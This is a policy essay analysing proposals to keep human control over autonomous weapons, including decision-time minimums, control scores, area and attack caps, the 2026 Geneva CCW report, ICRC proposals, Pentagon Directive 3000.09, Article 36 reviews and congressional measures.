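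This is compatible with CNA's finding that the operator failed to check the target, because someone who doesn't realise an order will launch a missile has less reason to check first.

The second shootdown is more revealing because nobody had decided to fire at that aircraft, even though the Army had added a human step and a person took it. A log would show a human order before the launch. Giving the operator more time to check might have helped the Tornado's crew, but the Navy pilot needed a tactical director who understood the controls.

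Americans for Responsible Innovation sees these cases as part of a pattern and cites a study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who found that decades of automated air defence had made a reduced human role seem normal. The two shootdowns show that a crew can have formal control without making the decision. They can't establish how often crews just approve what the system proposes, since successful interventions attract less attention.

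### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The exemption would clearly cover the Phalanx, which is sensible for a ship under attack. It would probably also cover the Patriot, so the rule might not apply to the weapon whose failures the group uses to argue for it. The proposal therefore deals mainly with attacks on slower targets, where five seconds is a very low minimum.

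The group's lower bound of five seconds for human judgement comes partly from a laboratory study of automated driving. By the group's account, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. But the group also argues that Patriot operators with ten seconds or less could not process a recommendation and override it. If that is right, five seconds is too short for the kind of decision those operators faced.

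Driving is also a poor guide to some targeting decisions. A driver can look up and see whether a lorry is in the way, but an officer may need to know whether a building is still a barracks, and looking at a picture of it for longer won't help. For example, the five-second test would not have ruled out the school in Minab as a target.

A minimum review time for each target does little to limit how many targets are approved. At five seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes without breaking the rule. Even the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described for Lavender were four times as long as the minimum.

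Congress would have to decide what happens when the five seconds run out. The group wants weapons to be semi-autonomous by default, which suggests that a weapon should hold fire until someone approves the attack. But a "decision window" could also mean that the weapon fires unless someone objects, in which case an attack could go ahead because the operator was distracted.

The proposal does have practical advantages. Engineers can build in a delay, inspectors can check it, and a commander who wanted to go faster would have to justify doing so. The group accepts that time is not enough without training, clear displays and a culture in which people feel responsible for questioning the machine.

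The Cove's suggestions for the Australian Army focus on how people use the time they have to approve a strike. It describes a fictional commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an AI recommends with a confidence of 0.94. In one suggested procedure, the operator would state the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each before approving. A second person would have to authorise strikes above a certain level of risk. A legal officer would ask five questions, the last being what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds.

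That last question is a better test than a fixed delay. If the commander would ask whether families still live in the building, the strike isn't ready, however long the review has taken. But tired people can go through a checklist without thinking, just as they can press a button without thinking.

### Giving control a score

Nayak and colleagues try to express meaningful human control as a number from 0 to 1. Their scheme, which drew on tracking and tracing, covers state cyber weapons that choose their own targets. An assessor scores how well the state understands the weapon (*C*), can predict its actions (*P*) and can override it (*O*), how much time there is to intervene (*T*), and how well outsiders can audit it afterwards (*A*). The total is

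0.25*C* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*.

The pass mark rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian. With the values Nayak and colleagues chose, it is

0.70π + 0.28.

A π of 0.85 gives a pass mark of 0.875, and a wholly civilian target gives 0.98. Nayak and colleagues call the weights and other settings illustrative because they had no data to derive them from.

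They gave eleven known cyber operations scores between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them failed at both pass marks. To show that a system could pass, they invented a defensive one with a kill switch, a log of its actions and regular review by legislators. It scored 0.91, enough for the lower pass mark but not the higher one.

Nayak and colleagues then had three separate instances of a large language model score the same cases without seeing the original marks. All three gave the invented system between 0.80 and 0.82, below even the lower pass mark. They also gave the real operations lower scores than the original marks, with none above 0.37. Nayak and colleagues conclude that the scheme can reliably identify poor control, but that it remains open whether any usable system would pass. The three sets of scores were close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because language models can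 share the same mistakes. The human expert panel that Nayak and colleagues recommend has not yet met.

A more basic problem is that a weapon can do badly on one component and still pass, because the marks are added together. Although the scheme wasn't designed for guns, suppose a Phalanx on automatic gets full marks for everything except time, where it gets zero. Its total is 0.90, above the lower pass mark, even though an override is of very little use without time to operate it. Nayak and colleagues recognise a similar case, in which a weapon with full marks elsewhere passes despite scoring only 0.60 for override, so they require a separate check of each component. That is a good rule, but once assessors apply it, the total adds very little to the assessment.

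The highest pass mark, 0.98, is also odd because a system with perfect scores would pass even for a wholly civilian target, which the law forbids attacking however well people control the weapon. Nayak and colleagues say that passing does not certify compliance, but a government could easily claim that it does.

A delay and a score measure only the conditions that make judgement possible. The share of errors that reviewers catch is a better measure of whether they used their judgement, and a force can estimate it by planting mistakes in an exercise run at wartime speed. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 independent planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. The force should also count how many valid targets reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected every target would catch every mistake.

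Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, and testers can't plant kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. But an exercise lets people discover what their controls do before using them in combat. It might have shown a Patriot crew that an order to make the launchers ready could also make them fire.

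## Defining the limit by target, place and duration

Besides reviewing an unreliable weapon carefully, militaries can make it safer by using it only where it has little opportunity to do harm. That restriction is much of the reason people trust an automatic Phalanx at sea. Lawmakers could make it a rule by limiting what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

### What a boundary and a timer can do

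Suppose a drone hunts for tanks over *A* square kilometres for *T* hours. The area holds ρ civilian vehicles per square kilometre when the drone arrives, and *r* more drive in each hour. If the drone examines each of them once and wrongly attacks a share *f*, the average number of wrong attacks is

(ρ*A* + *rT*) × *f*.

If the drone's settings also cap its attacks at *K*, the number of wrong attacks can never exceed *K*.

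The manufacturer can improve *f*, but the commander sets *A*, *T* and *K*, and determines ρ and *r* by choosing the place. In an invented example, ten square kilometres of open country hold 2 civilian vehicles, and 3 more arrive each hour. A drone that wrongly attacks 1% of them would make an average of 0.08 wrong attacks in a two-hour mission. Over a town of the same size, with 2,000 civilian vehicles and 300 more arriving each hour, the same drone would average 26. A cap of two attacks would prevent most of these, but the two it allowed would probably both hit civilians, because nearly every vehicle there is civilian.

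The cap limits wrong attacks even if nobody has measured *f*. An untested classifier that mistook every car for a tank could still make only two wrong attacks. But the cap has to cover the whole operation, since a thousand drones with one attack each could destroy a thousand civilian vehicles in the same fog. The cap also doesn't limit the number of people killed in each attack, so hitting a full bus would count as a single mistake.

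These limits change the setting but not the AI's performance *q*. A tight enough setting may lower the capability band's upper threshold *U* so far that software from the 1980s can meet it.

### The elements that the UN group adopted

The rules under discussion in Geneva combine limits of this kind with outright bans. They would come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. (In Geneva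 it was already the early hours of September 5, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock.)

Diplomats call the structure a two-tier approach. The first tier bans weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the second restricts the rest.

Paragraph 25 sets out which weapons the report covers. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". With no operator stepping in, the combination can identify a target, select it and engage it "in a way that results in loss of life". The December 2025 draft by the expert group (the GGE on LAWS) used "functionally integrated" where the adopted text uses "operating together", and its main definition did not mention loss of life.

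*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, explains why the first change may matter. A weather station can supply a missile battery with data, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they could still be "operating together". The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. In a network where any sensor may find a target and any launcher may fire, the combination that counts as the weapon could change from one attack to the next.

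This broad definition usefully covers the earlier example of fifty drones that get their targets from a model in a data centre. The model and the drones plainly operate together, so they count as one weapon system wherever the software runs. But the definition might also count analysis software as part of a weapon merely because it can supply one with data.

The words about loss of life result from a long dispute over the term "lethal". In March 2025, as Reaching Critical Will reported, Singapore wanted the term to mean weapons "designed to kill", and the United States, Israel and South Korea supported other narrow readings. Norway replied that a definition based on weapons designed to kill people would cover only anti-personnel systems. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the group adopted the paragraph that whether it covers a system depends on what the system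 can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. That reading would include the Phalanx, because a gun meant for missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft. A navy that disagreed could still cite the words "loss of life".

The chair also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets", which closely resembles the Pentagon's "specific target group". It means targets determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If people set only a category, such as tanks of a certain model, and the system chooses among them, the system remains within the definition. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help a drone tell the tanks of a scattered formation from others nearby.

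### The ban and the measures

The most important ban in the December draft covered weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances of their use. Because the ban depends on those circumstances, the same drone might be legal over a desert and illegal over a town.

To keep effects within bounds, the draft then said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. It said they should also confine the weapon to a "defined perimeter" and restrict it to "military objects". The draft used "should" for all of these measures and gave no maximum for any of them, so a state that allowed a drone to roam 1,000 square kilometres for a week would still have set a perimeter and a duration.

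According to the chair's summary, the adopted report still contains prohibitions and specifies how people exercise control. One measure restricts changes to a weapon's mission. Turkey put on record that it understood this measure to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorised beforehand.

### What the drafters took out

Between December and September, the text lost some provisions, and others came and went.

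Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. The provision was still in the July 2026 draft, but the chair deleted it on September 3. According to United Nations (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia also wanted the text to address the risk that exported weapons end up in the wrong hands.

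The restriction to military objects disappeared earlier, between the December and July drafts, and the changes that the chair announced on September 3 did not restore it.

The December draft did not mention predictability or reliability. The July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", in the Red Cross's summary, and added traceability and explainability. On September 3 the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms, and he tried to keep them by defining them more closely. The report the group adopted contained none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch says that other material was also removed, including every reference to design and development and the only reference to ethical considerations, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted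 on weakening the text.

Deleting the provision on stockpiling leaves the text aimed mainly at the use of a weapon, so an army could buy an unlawful one and promise not to use it. Deleting the reliability requirement weakens the ban itself, because it is hard to anticipate what a weapon will do if nobody has to show that it behaves predictably. Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

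### Two additions from the Red Cross

In August, before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two additions to the July draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but argued that a future treaty should do more than restate existing law.

The first addition would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording resembles the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The addition would prohibit a weapon triggered by detecting the shape of a person but not one triggered by detecting the shape of a tank, even though there are people in the tank.

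The Red Cross's reasons for this ban are mostly practical and don't depend on the argument that killing by machine violates dignity. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. If armies had these weapons, police forces might use them too, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get hold of them.

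The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". The law recognises four ways in which an object can become a military target. A tank is one by its nature. A school becomes one by use if soldiers fire from its windows, and a hotel by purpose if an army is about to move its headquarters there. A mountain pass can be one because of its location. Only the tank keeps its status whatever people are doing in or around it, so a weapon that attacks tanks depends less on information about what has changed since somebody planned the attack.

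The December draft's "military objects" was vaguer, but the Red Cross treats it as an earlier version of the same restriction.

### Four cases

The two additions exclude fewer attacks in some cases, and more in others, than their short wording might suggest.

| Case | General law and the ban on unpredictable effects | No targeting of people | Only objects that are military by nature |
|---|---|---|---|
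| Tank in open country | Lawful if the commander can anticipate and limit the effects | Allows the attack | Allows the attack |
| Bus carrying troops | Lawful only while the bus is a military target | Allows the attack if the weapon looks for the bus | Forbids it |
| Crew surrendering beside their tank | Attacking the crew is unlawful | Does not stop a weapon that looks for the tank | Does not stop it |
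| Missile approaching a ship | Lawful | Allows the attack | Allows the attack |

A tank in open country is the easiest case on land, but restricting a weapon to military objects limits only what it is supposed to attack. If the classifier mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, a target list limited to tanks does not protect the farmer. Limits on area and duration protect him better because they reduce the chance that the drone comes across his harvester.

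The Red Cross uses the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers. Suppose a commander learns at noon that such a bus is heading to the front and sends a drone to look for it. The soldiers get off at 12:20 and the driver picks up villagers. At 12:30 the drone finds the bus and destroys it. The classifier has identified the right bus, so the strike would count as a success in a reliability test. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would have prevented this attack without any improvement in the software.

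That protection also helps an enemy, who could move troops in buses and pickup trucks that no autonomous weapon could lawfully search for. The disadvantage is limited, because a force could still attack those vehicles with weapons that people aim. If a pilot marks a bus and a jammer then cuts the link, the drone is following a target that a person selected, so it isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. But the soldiers might get off during the last minute of its flight, when the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

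The Red Cross mentions surrender as a reason to ban weapons that target people, but a tank crew can surrender too. A drone that looks for tanks does not look for people and would still target an abandoned tank, so both additions would allow a weapon that kills the crew standing next to it with their hands up. The general law protects them, but the drone cannot detect that they have surrendered. A short mission makes this less likely, and requiring someone to watch the attack would help more where the communications link holds. The Red Cross claims only that objects of this kind carry a significantly lower risk of no longer being lawful targets when the weapon strikes.

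A gun that defends a ship against missiles fits the limits in the table well, except for the cap on the number of attacks. The missiles have no crew and no civilian use, and the gun covers a small area of sky. But if an enemy fires six missiles and the gun has to stop after four, the other two could sink the ship. A cap makes sense for a weapon that searches for targets but not for one that responds to incoming attacks, so a treaty would need different limits for the two.

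### What people can check without measuring the AI

These limits are practical because a military lawyer can check most of them before a mission by reading its settings, which specify a boundary, an end time, a maximum number of attacks and a list of target types. If the list includes buses or people, the lawyer can tell without running 30,000 trials that the mission breaks the Red Cross's rules.

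Other countries would find checking much harder. A drone's boundary is a few numbers in a file that its operator can change in a minute, and a program that recognises vehicles may need only new training pictures to recognise people. Turkey stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Outsiders would therefore learn about most violations afterwards, if at all, by examining wreckage. Code from the wreckage of the drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly showed which objects they had been trained to attack.

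Some of the limits also depend on performance. A lawyer can confirm that the target list contains only tanks, but whether the weapon attacks only tanks depends on *f*. The geographic boundary gives little protection if an enemy can feed the drone a false satellite position and lead it into the next valley.

### How predictable is enough

The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit leaves open the hardest question, which is how much uncertainty to allow. Anews notes that an operator who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ban must therefore allow some uncertainty, or it would prohibit every autonomous weapon and leave the second tier with nothing to regulate.

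The commander of the drone over open country could say in advance that it will destroy at most two vehicles, inside a certain boundary, before three o'clock. That limits its effects but may not count as anticipating them, because the commander doesn't know whether the vehicles will be tanks. A strict reader would want good evidence that they will be, which again depends on error rates. A lenient reader might accept the worst case if it was mild enough, as it would be in an empty desert but not beside a busy road.

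The drafting history does not show where the line falls between those readings. The July draft's "adequately predictable and reliable" set no figure, so someone would still have had to decide what was adequate, but keeping the phrase would have obliged states to produce the evidence. The chair's summary of the adopted text mentions only that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This requirement is weaker because an army could meet it with a drone that it knows often mistakes lorries for tanks.

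The Red Cross's additions would reduce the problem by ruling out the uses where prediction is hardest, but the problem would remain for tanks and missiles.

### The objections

Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons in full. In September it told other governments that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted more flexibility in the text on human judgement. Turkey, which has never joined the 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument and does not accept that its wording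 reflects settled customary law.

Russia has a point about much of the adopted text, because weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians are already illegal and repeating this adds little. Its argument is much weaker against the Red Cross's additions, which would forbid some attacks that the law now allows. Austria replies that it fears many national versions of the law if each country works out for itself what the old rules mean for new machines. The adopted text supports this fear, since the parties agreed on its words but recorded different views of what those words require.

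A better objection to the additions is that they could forbid a weapon that saves lives. In the invented checkpoint example, a machine fired on 10 civilian cars where soldiers would have fired on 50. But a car bomb is a civilian car used as a weapon, so it is not military by nature, and under the additions an autonomous gun could not lawfully fire at it. The Red Cross replies that it can hardly imagine such weapons being safe enough in real combat, but this is a forecast and could be wrong. In the example, however, a soldier advised by the machine did better still, so the restriction would lead to more deaths only where no person could take part in the decision.

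Other states' positions are harder to classify. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. In September 2026 China supported continued work on rules within the convention and a next step acceptable to everyone. Britain welcomed the adopted report and wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus. By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its parties.

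### The November 2026 conference

The forum works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but the proposal won little support.

The parties met again in Geneva from November 16, 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

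The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". He expected the work to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, so the two tiers remain the plan.

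Under the mandate, the expert group will develop the instrument's text and recommend what kind of instrument it should be, possibly a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

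Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the disagreements from the group's last week. The new mandate goes somewhat further than more deliberation, because it commits the parties to produce an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028, as either could have in 2026. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single country could veto that treaty, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

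## Who decides that a system is fit, and by what procedure

The Geneva talks have produced no binding limit, so each government decides which autonomous weapons its forces may use, usually by giving certain officials the power to approve or reject them. Requiring their approval can settle questions that tests leave open, such as how many tanks a weapon may miss to avoid hitting one bus, because someone has to answer them before signing.

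Officials can use that power to find the capability band's upper threshold *U* or to create it. If they set a standard beforehand and check the weapon against it, their approval means that its performance *q* has reached *U*. Without a standard, the approval itself sets *U*, and an unfit drone can become fit with no change to its software. The American procedure combines elements of both.

### A loitering drone under Directive 3000.09

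Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that circles over 20 square kilometres for an hour, looks for mobile rocket launchers and attacks up to two of them. Directive 3000.09 covers it. (Mines, cyber weapons and software that isn't part of a weapon system fall outside the directive.) Nobody chooses the particular launchers, so the drone is an autonomous weapon system, and most of those need approval from senior officials. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

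- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- weapons that defend a base, vehicle or ship with people in it against urgent or massed attacks, while an operator supervises;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, while an operator supervises;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment. The Phalanx qualifies, but the launcher-hunting drone doesn't, even though it also targets equipment, because it goes looking for targets. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs senior review unless somebody waives that requirement. The Pentagon, like the Red Cross, distinguishes between people and objects, but it uses the distinction to decide who must approve a weapon, not whether to forbid it.

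The company could avoid senior review by selling the same drone with its search function switched off, so that an operator has to pick each launcher. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Although officials must record why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use it autonomously without approval, changing a software setting may be enough to remove the need for three senior signatures.

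With its search function on, the drone goes through senior review twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
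| Wrong attacks | The design accounts for risks to non-targets and keeps to limits of time and area | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Later problems | Plans for testing exist | Someone monitors for changes, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

At the design stage, the company would have to show, for example, that the drone stops or asks its operator for instructions if it can't finish within its limits of one hour and 20 square kilometres. Before fielding, the Army would have to test the drone against people who use decoys and jammers.

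Approval covers a particular use of the weapon. The Army needs both approvals again before it sends the drone into forests instead of deserts, adds lorries to its target list or replaces its algorithm, but only if the new version differs "substantially" from the approved one. The directive doesn't define that word. If engineers retrain the classifier every two weeks, each update may be minor, but after a year the Army could have a drone that nobody reviewed. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, which helps them correct mistakes but also makes it easier for unreviewed changes to accumulate.

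In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the under secretaries or the vice chairman asks. The waiver clause has no time limit and doesn't define urgency. A waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

### "Sufficient confidence"

The directive gives no error rate for any of these steps. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and designers must reduce wrong attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The standard should also be higher when a mistake could do more harm.

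Officials could set a number for each weapon and write it into the approval, even though there are good reasons not to put a single number in a directive that covers both torpedoes and drones over towns. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

Without a number, "sufficient" depends on what the officials are afraid of. Let *a* be the cost of approving an unfit weapon, *d* the cost of holding back a fit one, and *P* the probability, given the tests, that the weapon is fit. Approval has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*a* and refusal one of *Pd*, so approval is the better choice when

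*P* > *a*/(*a* + *d*).

If approving an unfit drone would be 19 times as bad as delaying a fit one, officials should want to be 95% sure that the drone is fit before they approve it. If a war makes delay four times as bad, 83% is enough, even though the drone and its test results are the same. Two honest officials can therefore agree about how a weapon performs and still disagree about whether to approve it.

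The public can't work out the Pentagon's standard from past decisions. Just Security found no report that US forces have deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that they haven't. It mentions projects that may one day need senior review, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

The case for leaving the decision with these officials is that they know the military need, can see classified test results, are confirmed by the Senate and answer to an elected president. But they belong to the department that wants the weapon, and only government employees and serving members of the armed forces can sit on the working group that advises them.

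The standard may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered in June that the directive be updated by September 3. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, states that no new version had appeared by the end of September, and news reports up to early December mention none, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The memorandum requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so somebody must again decide what to require.

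### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a similar review.

Lawyers begin by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal, expected use, not every possible misuse.

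Engineers can answer most of these questions once for a rifle. But the answer to the aiming question for the launcher-hunting drone depends on how often its classifier mistakes a lorry for a launcher, so the lawyers need the same test results as everyone else.

The phrase "some or all circumstances" allows the lawyers to give a conditional answer, such as clearing the drone for use only in an empty desert. The review then sets the upper threshold for a particular setting, which is more useful than a general verdict. The answer may no longer hold if the drone's software or surroundings later change.

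Article 36 may also cover more systems than the American directive. A data-centre program that recommends targets is arguably a "means or method of warfare" even if it isn't a weapon, so a state bound by the protocol might have to review a program like Maven.

The main weakness is that each state judges its own weapons. Article 36 does not oblige a government to publish its findings or admit outside inspectors. After a week's work, a country could conclude that its drone is lawful without any other country knowing how it reached that conclusion.

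### The pressure to approve faster

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, quotes Hegseth arguing in a speech that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In the formula above, he was claiming that *d* is larger than *a*. That may be true of software that summarises documents, but it is much harder to defend for a weapon that could attack the wrong village.

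In April the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

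The first of these resembles the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons, although "actions" could also mean moving a sensor or drawing up a list. The chapter predicts what forces may need and doesn't approve any weapon, so the launcher-hunting drone would still need the required signatures. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it doesn't provide. The doctrine still indicates what commanders expect to ask for. The newest public version dates from 2018, so hardly anyone outside the government can check how the rest of the document qualifies these passages.

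A memo that Hegseth signed on September 28 affects approvals more directly. It covers weapons that shoot down or disable drones, many of which probably fall under the directive's exemptions for defence. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approval while the rest of the paperwork continues. A corrected version of the memo followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

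The memo makes it more trouble for an official to refuse a system than to approve it. Its defenders could answer that the old incentives favoured refusal just as strongly, because investigators will find the official who approved a gun that hit an airliner, but probably not the one whose delay left a base undefended. Both risks are real, and requiring officials to explain either decision in writing would give them less reason to favour one over the other.

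Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, so the limit doesn't have to shorten the testing. But it leaves the lawyers little time to ask for more tests if the results are unconvincing.

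Hegseth is also creating a headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. He announced it in a September 30 speech, saying "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command working by October 1. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

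The command wouldn't take over the senior review. But a provision in the Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its officers would know the weapons better than almost anyone, but they would be testing weapons that their command exists to promote, so a poor result would count against their programme.

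The evidence of a change in Britain is much weaker. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* relays a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This would be a major change if the AI selected targets without approval, but if it proposed targets for an officer to approve, British forces would be doing roughly what Maven's users already do. In either case, Britain would have to consider whether Article 36 requires a legal review, because it has joined the 1977 protocol.

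### What auditors found in ten projects

How well an approval procedure works depends on the people who run it. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and improve tactical decisions.

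Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said its requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules.

A careful team should find some risks, so that finding isn't necessarily bad news. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know about monitoring, though some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO selected the projects, so the results can't be generalised to all 300. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%.

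According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

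Before an AI weapon is fielded, Directive 3000.09 requires the three officials to verify that its use will be consistent with that plan. They can still reject a bad weapon while the plan is incomplete, but they have less guidance on what to check and fewer specialists to ask.

The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR.

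### Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would write the existing approval review into law and set criteria for testing, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). It would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, have a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

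The Republican majority accepted these provisions, which largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also draws on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep people in charge of lethal force, reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, so the text is not an attempt to stop them.

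Two of the requirements would be difficult to apply to the launcher-hunting drone. The first is for a means of intervention. If it has to work under jamming, the drone fails the requirement whenever it loses its link, but if the drone only needs a stop command that works while the link does, the requirement changes little. The second is for a record of the system's "logic". The drone could transmit the picture and the score that led to an attack, but a neural network has no readable logic to record.

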